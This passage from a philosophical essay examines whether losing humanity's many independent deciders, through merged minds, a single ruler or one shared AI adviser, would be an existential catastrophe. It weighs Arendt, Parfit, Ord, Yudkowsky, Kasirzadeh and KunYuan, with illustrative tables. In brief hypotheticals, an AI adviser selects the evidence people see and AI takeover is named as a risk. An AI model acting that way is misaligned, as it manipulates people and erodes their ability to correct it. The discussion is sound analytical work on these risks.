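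A hivemind might also solve problems that separate people cannot. Danaher and Petersen point out that modern science already needs large teams, and that it matters more that someone cures cancer than who does it. But those teams consist of separate people, so their success is at least as much an argument for cooperation as for merging.

The argument from impartiality draws on Derek Parfit, who thought that a person's identity over time consists only of overlapping memories, intentions and other mental links. When he came to believe this, he felt less isolated and closer to other people. Danaher and Petersen suggest that a hivemind would complete this change, because someone who saw everyone as part of one mind would have no reason to favour herself.

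Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues (2023), in *Merging Minds*, doubt that merging would make people impartial, since a collective mind could be partial too. A merged couple might favour itself over its neighbours, just as an ordinary couple does. If all of humanity merged, favouritism between people would end, but so would generosity, because there would be no one else to give to.

The last benefit the authors discuss is meaning. On most secular accounts, a meaningful life requires satisfying experiences, valuable achievements or both, and a group mind could have these. Nozick thought meaning comes from connecting with things beyond one's own limits, and joining a larger mind would be one way to do that. A group mind might also outlive its members, as companies outlive their founders. But a mind that contained all of humanity would have no people outside it to connect with. The group mind's longer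 life would benefit a member only if that member survived the merger, which the authors leave in doubt when they later compare complete merging to death.

### Three objections to the hivemind

Danaher and Petersen first consider the objection that people cannot simply abandon individuality. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that the motives in one human body must be reconciled in a single course of action, because the body can only do one thing at a time. Tim Christie argues that human morality rests on the biological fact that people are separate organisms, unlike bees in a hive.

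The authors reply that culture already makes people somewhat like bees, and that technology might remove the limits that Korsgaard and Christie describe. They also cite the philosopher Galen Strawson, who says he experiences himself as a succession of short-lived selves. Strawson's case supports their view less than they suggest, because someone can lack a strong sense of being the same person over time and still be quite separate from his neighbour.

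They add that individualism and the hivemind may be compatible, because the merged mind would itself be a very large individual. It could have many of the things people value about individuals, such as rights, choices and standards of its own. Plurality is an exception, because it requires several individuals.

The second objection is that communist and nationalist regimes have already put the group above the individual, with terrible results. Danaher and Petersen answer that these regimes were not trying to create a group mind, and that any resemblance may have led to disaster partly because the technology to create one did not exist. This is not entirely reassuring, because if Arendt is right, people's capacity to begin something new kept totalitarian rulers from fully succeeding. A technology that merged minds might remove that obstacle for a future ruler.

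The third objection they consider is about consent. They insist that nobody should have to join, but a critic might say that consent makes no sense once people stop thinking of themselves as individuals, or that agreeing to merge is like agreeing to become a slave. They reply that consent matters in today's world, so the transition should respect it. They also think slavery is the wrong comparison, because slaves lose their freedom but keep their sense of self. If merging dissolved the self, it would be more like assisted dying, which they think a person could reasonably choose for the sake of something much more valuable. They advise people to try partial merging first.

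The paper's conclusion is compatible with a great deal of plurality. The authors count any group of two or more as a society, and they call the hivemind one desirable possibility among others. Suppose all eight billion people merged into groups of equal size, each with one mind.

| People in each merged mind | Number of minds |
|---|---|
| 2 | Four billion |
| 1,000 | Eight million |
| One million | 8,000 |
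| Eight billion | One |

The arguments from intimacy and meaning seem as strong in the first row as in the last, and perhaps stronger, because the merged minds in the first row could still befriend one another. A person could therefore accept all of Danaher and Petersen's arguments for merging and still think the outcome in the last row would be a great loss.

### Partial and unequal mergers

Later papers examine cases between separate minds and a single mind. Lyreskog and colleagues describe an experiment in which the brains of three monkeys jointly controlled a marker in three dimensions. Each monkey could move the marker in only two dimensions, so none could reach the target alone. They reached it together without knowing that the others existed.

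Most philosophical accounts of joint action require the participants to intend to act together, and the monkeys had no such intention. People in a network might likewise contribute to a decision that none of them would recognise as their own. They could form one decision unit, in this report's sense, without noticing. They would still decide separately about everything outside the network, as the monkeys did about when to sleep.

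Zohny and Savulescu (2024), in *When Two Become One*, imagine a patient called Sarah who exchanges thoughts and moods with her partner through electronic devices. Whenever she begins to doubt the relationship, he secretly stimulates her brain to make her feel more attached. He would then be controlling her mind while the two appeared to be merging. Larger networks could also be unequal if a few members received everyone's information and the rest only supplied it. A merger of that kind would resemble *Single ruler* more than *Merged mind*.

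Whether people survive a merger may depend on how fast it happens. Zohny and Savulescu argue that a sudden merger could break most of the direct links between a person's earlier and later memories, intentions and character, which would be a kind of death. A gradual merger might preserve these links. If a sudden merger kills people in this sense, that is a reason to think headcount falls in *Merged mind*.

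A merged mind might not be fully unified, either. Surgeons have cut the connection between the two halves of some patients' brains to treat severe epilepsy. When researchers asked each half of one such boy's brain what he wanted to be, one half answered a racing driver and the other a draftsman. If one person's brain can seem to hold two ambitions, a mind spread over eight billion brains might hold many.

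Zohny and Savulescu nevertheless think that the ordinary ethics of patient care could handle most mergers. A fully merged couple with coherent wishes would be one patient, and a partly merged couple would be two patients whose interests might conflict. Lyreskog and colleagues suggest that it may matter whether a merger is reversible. We may have to treat the result of an irreversible merger as one individual, while the members of a reversible one may still be responsible as separate people.

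### What consent can change

If everyone freely agreed to merge, the objection based on the separateness of persons would lose most of its strength, but something valuable could still disappear. A composer who freely burns the only copy of her best symphony wrongs nobody, but the world is worse for losing it.

It is also doubtful that anyone could know enough about merging minds to consent to it. A note in *Should We Use Technology to Merge Minds?* (Danaher and Nyholm 2021) suggests that merging may be a "transformative experience", the philosopher L. A. Paul's term for an experience that people cannot rationally evaluate before having it. Trying a partial merger first would help, but two people who had shared their thoughts for an afternoon might still have little idea what it would be like to have no separate thoughts.

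The merged mind's later contentment would not settle the matter. Zohny and Savulescu consider a Parkinson's patient who asks in advance that doctors preserve her personality. Treatment changes it anyway, but she likes her new self and refuses to go back. Someone could likewise leave instructions, before merging, to be separated if her deepest values changed. If the merged mind no longer wanted anyone to follow those instructions, it would be unclear whose wishes should prevail.

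The number of people who consent can also be misleading. If all eight billion people in *Shared adviser* merged because the adviser recommended it, their consent would reflect close to one independent judgement. Even separate decisions could become less free as the merger grew, because those who refused would have fewer and fewer people to talk to, until the last had nobody. Children born later could not have agreed to live in a world where everyone else was already one mind.

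Consent therefore matters more for judging how people merged than for judging the result. It matters most when a merger is small, gradual and reversible, because people can then learn from others' experience and change their minds.

### Whether free agreement loses anything

In *Free agreement*, people reach one conclusion without losing the ability to reach another. When they agree that 17 is prime, nothing of value seems to be lost. Arendt observes in *Ideology and Terror* that even completely lonely people can be sure that two and two make four. She calls such truths empty because they reveal nothing. Agreement about them doesn't show that plurality has declined.

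The Hannah Arendt Center's *Plurality* (2016) contrasts Arendt with the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who imagined the public sphere as a space of consensus. Arendt thought that public action reveals people's differences, because they have different histories and no two people act or speak in exactly the same way. A landlord and a tenant, for example, can support the same law and still see it from different positions. Even complete agreement about politics would therefore leave plurality in Arendt's sense intact, as long as people could still speak for themselves and begin something new.

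If everyone freely chose the same religion, work and music, someone who values variety among lives might see a loss. A welfarist would see a loss only if people's lives went worse as a result. But the number of independent deciders would not have fallen, because each person would still have decided alone.

However, it might be hard to keep the agreement free for long. Mill warned in *On Liberty* that people who never hear a true opinion challenged come to hold it as a "dead dogma", without knowing the reasons for it. The first generation would have worked out their views separately, but their grandchildren, who had never met anyone with a different view, might simply inherit them. The grandchildren would then share an influence that could mislead them all.

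## Whether its loss would be a catastrophe in its own right

A world in which everyone is alive and comfortable does not look like a catastrophe. The following argument says that it could still be an existential catastrophe if it had lost its independent deciders:

1. Humanity's long-term potential includes its ability to keep questioning and changing its course.
2. That ability depends on having many independent deciders.
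3. Humanity could lose those deciders permanently.
4. Humanity could therefore suffer an existential catastrophe while everyone remained alive.

The conclusion does not quite follow, even if all three premises are true. An existential catastrophe destroys most of humanity's potential, so losing the ability to change course would be one only if that ability accounted for much of what makes the future valuable.

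### Whether a good future needs revision

Some of Ord's ideas support the first premise. According to *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024), he treats humanity's potential as the whole set of futures open to it. He proposes that people first make the world safe and then hold a *Long Reflection*, a patient, collective discussion of what to do with that potential. People who had lost the ability to question their course could not hold such a discussion.

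Cremer and Kemp think the plan has its steps in the wrong order. People can't wait until the world is safe to ask which futures are valuable, because they need some idea of the answer to tell what threatens those futures. The same criticism applies to the first premise, because including the ability to revise in humanity's potential is already a judgement about value. But it is a fairly modest judgement, since people with very different values can all want to be able to correct their mistakes.

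A more direct objection is that a good future might need no revision. Ord writes that losing our potential means "getting locked into a bad set of futures". If humanity had already found the best way to live, being unable to change it would do no harm.

Nobody could be sure humanity had found the right course. Slave-owning societies were often confident about their values too. The value of being able to change course depends on how likely the current one is to be mistaken. Suppose, with invented figures, that a future on the right course is worth 100 and one on a mistaken course is worth 20. Suppose also that if people can still change a mistaken course, they eventually correct it, and the future is worth 90.

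| Chance that the course is mistaken | Expected value if people can revise it | Expected value if they can't | Share of value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99 | 92 | 7% |
| 50% | 95 | 60 | 37% |
| 90% | 91 | 28 | 69% |

A loss of 7% would be serious but would hardly destroy humanity's potential, while a loss of 69% might. The first premise therefore matters most if plurality disappears early, when people still have much to learn.

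The table also assumes that people only change course for the better. Hanson's worry about cultural drift is a reason to doubt this. If people on the right course had about a 10% chance of permanently abandoning it, the benefit in the first row would disappear.

### Whether one agent could revise itself

A single thoughtful agent might be able to question its own aims without help from others. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, describes an AI that would do something like this. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would respect his decision but not his *volition*, which is roughly what he would choose if he knew the facts. Yudkowsky proposes that a superintelligent AI work out what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and act where those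 wishes agree.

An AI like this could have the final say over the whole world without permanently setting the world's course, because the process could rewrite or replace itself if people's extrapolated wishes called for it. That seems to contradict the second premise.

However, this AI's ability to revise would depend on many people. Yudkowsky wants it to model how people would influence one another as they matured, rather than what each person would become after deciding everything alone in a "padded cell". In deciding whether to act, it would weigh how widely people agreed against how strongly others disagreed, so a firm preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. It would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. It would leave options open and wait where the future depended on choices people had not yet made.

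These safeguards would work badly in a world that had lost its plurality. In *Shared adviser*, the AI would find eight billion people who agreed on almost everything, and almost no firm minority to outweigh a mistaken majority. The AI might correct for this by estimating what people would want if they understood how the adviser had shaped them. But it would then have to predict how people would think for themselves, without any examples of them having done so.

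The proposal is therefore not a clear counterexample to the second premise. At most it suggests that one agent could keep the ability to revise by consulting or simulating many people. If the simulated people were detailed enough to form their own judgements, plurality would survive inside the AI, but if the AI only predicted what people would say, the ability to revise would depend on one system's predictions.

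It is also unclear whether coherent extrapolated volition could work. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes it as a goal for someone extremely confident that they can give an AI complicated goals. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* warns that people's values may not converge, and reports that Yudkowsky considered his 2004 text obsolete almost as soon as he published it.

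A purer counterexample would be an agent with nobody to consult or simulate, such as a merged mind that spent one year in every hundred looking for flaws in its own beliefs. It would probably find some, as individual scientists do. It would be much less likely to find flaws in its standards for judging beliefs, because it would apply the same standards every time. The second premise is therefore too strong. One agent can revise its course to some extent, but many independent deciders are more likely to notice mistakes that any one of them would miss. This weaker premise implies that losing plurality would reduce humanity's potential, perhaps greatly, but not necessarily destroy it.

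### When the loss would be permanent

The obvious objection to the third premise is that people can stop consulting an adviser whenever they like. Sienicki and Sienicki require anyone who claims that a loss is irreversible to explain why every realistic route to recovery would stay closed. Showing that people had failed to recover by a certain date is not enough.

Two hypothetical versions of *Shared adviser* show why the date alone is not enough. In both, people have a 1% chance of starting to think for themselves again in the first year. That chance stays the same every year in one version, but shrinks by a fiftieth each year in the other as skills and institutions decay.

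| Time under the adviser | No recovery yet, if the annual chance stays at 1% | No recovery yet, if the annual chance shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 90% | 91% |
| 100 years | 37% | 65% |
| 1,000 years | 0.004% | 61% |

After ten years, an observer could hardly tell the two worlds apart, even though people in one will almost certainly recover eventually and people in the other probably never will. To claim that the loss is permanent, someone would have to show that the chance of recovery was shrinking and likely to keep shrinking.

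Lost skills are one reason the loss of plurality might be a catastrophe in its own right. In a 2026 essay, KunYuan, the founder of a small AI research lab in Singapore, distinguishes the degradation of an ability from a *rupture* between generations. An adult who has relied on AI for years can remember working things out and can practise it again. A student who has always had AI choose the topic, find the sources and arrange the argument may never have learned how, may not realise that anything is missing, and could not teach the skill to the next generation.

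KunYuan also describes "self-locking". Once schools and employers depend on AI, anyone who works through problems unaided will be slower than their competitors, so pressure to be efficient and competitive discourages the unaided work that recovery would require.

The freedom to switch the adviser off may not help much either. As KunYuan points out, people have to recognise a mistake before they can overrule it. If the adviser also chooses the evidence they see, they may have no reason to suspect a mistake.

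This is plausible, but the essay offers no evidence that a generation has lost the ability to judge or could not regain it. Children would still be born able to learn, and books written before the adviser existed might survive. KunYuan also accepts that AI can strengthen people's judgement, so a future AI tutor might make its pupils find their own answers.

Losing independent institutions could make recovery harder. Someone who doubts the adviser can change little unless a newspaper prints the objection, a court hears it or a party takes it up. Those institutions might have closed, or they might consult the adviser themselves. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that safeguards that look separate can fail together if they depend on the same sources of information. If a country's court, regulator and ombudsman all relied on the adviser, together they might protect it no better than one of them would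 alone.

There might also be nobody outside to object, as in a bad singleton. Even dissatisfied people might not know that anything better was possible.

These three obstacles could reinforce one another, but they don't make permanence certain. The third premise is only that the loss could be permanent, and the obstacles make that plausible for *Shared adviser*. Rule by one person or a merger of minds would need a different explanation. Showing that an actual loss was permanent would take much more evidence.

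### A catastrophe, a dystopia or a risk factor

A loss of plurality could be a catastrophe in itself, or a kind of dystopia or lock-in that existing definitions already cover, or something that makes other catastrophes more likely. It could also be all three.

The loss of plurality would be a catastrophe in its own right only if it would be terrible even if people's lives went well and nothing else went wrong. Someone who agrees with Arendt about action might think it would be, but a welfarist would not. This classification is the most controversial because it depends entirely on plurality having great value of its own.

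Existing definitions already cover the worst cases, so these need no new term. If *Single ruler* became permanent and its people lived badly, it would be what Ord calls an enforced dystopia. *Shared adviser* is less clearly a desired dystopia. Most people there want the arrangement, but a dystopia has little or no value, and eight billion comfortable lives seem to have a lot.

The EA Forum entry on dystopia notes that whether a world counts as one depends on the moral theory. Classical utilitarians might call a future dystopian if everyone always lived as well as the most privileged people in today's richest countries, because far happier worlds were possible. By the same reasoning, they might call *Shared adviser* a dystopia if the adviser never helped people become happier than they are now, but they would be objecting to the missing happiness rather than to the lack of independent deciders.

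The entry also describes a case in which independent judgement does not protect against dystopia. The writer Scott Alexander imagined a society where everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must unite to kill anyone who breaks either rule. Every citizen hates the system, and all of them may have reached that opinion independently, but nobody dares to be the first to disobey and they have no way of acting together.

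Loss of plurality has the best claim to be a risk factor. Sienicki and Sienicki divide the total chance of an existential outcome into two parts:

P(C) × (1 − Q) + the chance of an existential outcome without C

Here C is a civilisation-scale catastrophe, P(C) is its probability, and Q is the chance that humanity avoids every existential outcome if C happens. The formula holds by definition and is given without estimates for any of its terms. Loss of plurality could raise P(C) by spreading one mistake to everyone, and could lower Q by leaving fewer people able to respond in different ways. It could also raise the last term if people gradually lost control without any sudden disaster.

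For example, suppose P(C) is 2% and Q is 90%, so the first part of the total is 0.2%. If everyone came to rely on one adviser, P(C) might rise to 4% and Q might fall to 70%. The first part would then be 1.2%, six times as high.

The effect could also go the other way. If a world authority prevented most of the disasters that single actors can cause, P(C) might fall from 2% to 0.5%. Even if Q fell to 60% because nobody outside the authority could correct its mistakes, the first part would still be 0.2%. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore recommend comparing the combined risk instead of Q alone. A measure that mainly prevented recoverable catastrophes would make people safer, but it would lower Q because the remaining catastrophes would be harder to survive.

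Unlike the other two classifications, this one can apply to a temporary loss. If everyone relied on one adviser for only ten years, a single error could still do enormous damage. It can also apply whether or not plurality is valuable in itself. Whether it applies to a particular loss of plurality is an empirical question, since that loss might raise some risks and lower others.

### Whether to widen or narrow the concept

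Many writers on existential risk have a sudden event in mind. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) quotes Ord as saying that by a catastrophe he means "a single decisive event". If people came to depend on an adviser over sixty years without any such event, the result would not be a catastrophe in his sense, however bad it was.

Kasirzadeh would also count slow routes to catastrophe. She keeps Ord's idea of the outcome, which is extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential, but distinguishes *decisive* risks, such as a sudden AI takeover, from *accumulative* ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms weaken society until it collapses after an event it would once have survived.

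Her main example is set in 2040. Years of manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance, unemployment and rights violations have left people distrustful and institutions weak. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents, financial markets collapse, and riots and wars follow. No country can organise a global response because each has its own crisis.

She considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity or preventing recovery. She replies that the modern world is much more connected, as COVID-19 showed when it disrupted economies everywhere. Connectedness explains how a collapse could spread worldwide, but not why it would last. By Sienicki and Sienicki's standard, she would also need to show why the survivors could not rebuild.

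Her argument makes it easier to treat loss of plurality as a risk factor, since dependence on a few sources could be one of the harms that slowly weaken society. But the people in her example are divided and can't cooperate, which is quite different from all thinking alike. The example is therefore a reason to take slow catastrophes seriously, but not evidence about loss of plurality.

KunYuan would add a new kind of outcome, called *subjecthood death*, in which people remain alive and institutions still work, but humans no longer form judgements, take responsibility or shape their own future. For example, an AI system might select the precedents for a judge, rank the relevant laws and draft the opinion, and the judge might then change some wording and sign it. The record would show a human decision, although the AI system had done most of the judging.

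Subjecthood death concerns how well people judge, not how many judge independently, and either can change without the other. In the example of 1,000 firms run by unrelated AI systems, the managers have stopped judging but the number of independent deciders has not fallen. If everyone obeyed one exceptionally thoughtful woman, she at least would still be exercising judgement in KunYuan's sense, but there would be only one decider.

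KunYuan does not claim that subjecthood death has already happened. KunYuan counts a harm as an existential risk of this kind only if it affects basic capacities such as judgement and responsibility, spreads across many areas of life, is hard to reverse, and damages the abilities of later generations. These would also be sensible tests for claims about plurality. They would exclude cases such as a town relying on one newspaper, a profession using one bad textbook, or a world following an adviser for a weekend.

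Cremer and Kemp would prefer to separate questions that the concept of existential risk combines. *Extinction ethics* asks what would be good or bad about human extinction. *Existential ethics* asks what is good or bad about different forms of society, now and in the distant future. They would also separate both from the scientific study of what makes global catastrophes and extinction more likely.

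Under their scheme, existential ethics addresses whether a world with one decider would be bad, and scientists address whether relying on one adviser makes extinction more likely. A welfarist and a follower of Arendt could therefore agree about the danger of extinction but disagree about the value of plurality.

Cremer and Kemp also expect people to agree much more that extinction would be bad than on what would count as lost potential. They complain that journalists have reported Ord's one-in-six estimate for existential catastrophe as if it were the chance of extinction. Estimates of existential risk would be even easier to misread if they also included a comfortable world with too few deciders.

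Their other complaint about existing definitions is that nobody has specified how severe a loss must be, or how likely it must be to be permanent. Loss of plurality has the same problem. It is unclear whether a fall in the effective number from 1,000 to 100 would be drastic, and the answer could depend on the type of decision and the formula used to calculate the number.

They reject the sharp division between existential risks and risk factors, because nobody understands society well enough to know which disasters could end it directly. They recommend asking how much a process raises the overall chance of extinction, and by what route. That seems a better question to ask about loss of plurality than whether it counts as an existential risk, although it leaves out any harm unrelated to extinction.

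None of these authors discusses the effective number of independent deciders. Kasirzadeh and KunYuan each provide part of a case for a wider concept, but neither argues that a fall in that number would be a catastrophe by itself.

### Why extinction would usually be worse

Plurality can disappear while everyone lives, but extinction would also end it, because no deciders would be left. Someone who values plurality in itself therefore has an extra reason to fear extinction.

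Extinction is normally worse than a loss of plurality, because it takes away everyone's life as well as whatever was valuable about plurality. It is also certain to be permanent for *Homo sapiens*, whereas people might recover from a loss of plurality.

This reasoning fails if the surviving lives are bad enough. If a permanent ruler tortured most of the population, many people would think extinction less bad. The reasoning might also fail if something better could follow humanity's disappearance. Another intelligent species with many independent deciders might evolve millions of years later, whereas a single decider who controlled the planet might never allow it. That is a very speculative reason to prefer extinction to any other outcome, but it shows that logic alone doesn't settle which outcome is worse.

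### Fifty settlements or one adviser

*Scattered survivors* and *Shared adviser* are harder to compare because they involve different losses. The 10,000 survivors have lost nearly everyone they knew and most of their technology, but they still have to think for themselves. The adviser's eight billion followers still have hospitals, libraries and factories, but they have almost no practice making decisions.

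If the survivors' population grew by 1% a year, it would take about 1,370 years to return to eight billion. At 0.1% a year, it would take about 13,600. In the meantime, the fifty settlements would offer some protection against extinction. Even if each had a 90% chance of dying out, the chance that all fifty would do so is only about 0.5% if they failed independently. That chance could be far higher if the disaster had also ruined the climate everywhere.

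The adviser's followers could recover much faster. Children start school every year, and if schools taught them to judge for themselves, there might be millions of independent deciders within a few decades. However, somebody would have to decide to do that, and only the adviser judges independently. A good adviser might tell people to rely on it less. If it didn't, a comfortable population might see no reason to change.

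The survivors, by contrast, don't need to choose independence, because each settlement has to decide for itself when to plant and how to treat a fever. This makes their plurality safer, even though they are more likely to die out.

Which world has lost more depends on what people value. Cremer and Kemp point out that, under Bostrom's definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress would be an existential catastrophe. So would survivors staying in small villages forever. People who care most about freedom or equality might disagree and prefer the villages to a technologically advanced world where people always do what they are told.

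Sienicki and Sienicki treat survival, the capacities of civilisation and human influence as separate, and hold that keeping one does not make up for permanently losing another. *Scattered survivors* could become an existential catastrophe if civilisation were permanently lost, and *Shared adviser* could become one if human influence were. If both losses were still recoverable, neither scenario would be an existential catastrophe yet, although nearly eight billion people would already have died in *Scattered survivors*.

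### How much extinction risk to accept

Some policies reduce one of these dangers by increasing the other. A world authority might make extinction less likely but independent judgement harder to preserve. To compare the two, let a future with many deciders be worth 1 and extinction be worth 0. If a future with one decider is worth w, then removing a 10% chance of permanently losing plurality is worth an extra extinction risk of up to

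10% × (1 − w)

| Moral view | Value of a future with one decider (w) | Highest extra extinction risk worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Only welfare matters, and people would live equally well | 1 | None |
| People's lives would go slightly worse if they didn't run them | 0.9 | 1% |
| Plurality accounts for half the value of the future | 0.5 | 5% |
| Almost nothing has value without plurality | 0.01 | 9.9% |
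| A single decider would make most lives miserable | −1 | 20% |

Someone who holds the view in the third row should support an authority that creates a 10% chance of permanently losing plurality only if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than five percentage points. If people had an even chance of quickly regaining their independence, the reduction would only need to exceed 2.5 points.

Cremer and Kemp mention the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who thinks extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because billions of future people would never be born. On her view, the value of the distant future would not settle whether extinction is worse than a loss of plurality, and a sudden extinction that killed everyone in terror would be far worse than a gentle slide into dependence. Someone who believes in strong individual rights might refuse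 to force an adviser on people even if doing so made extinction less likely.

The people who would bear these risks disagree about which row is right, and Cremer and Kemp argue that those people should decide together which risks are worth taking. This is a reason to choose while there are still many independent deciders, because a vote in *Shared adviser* might only repeat the adviser's opinion.
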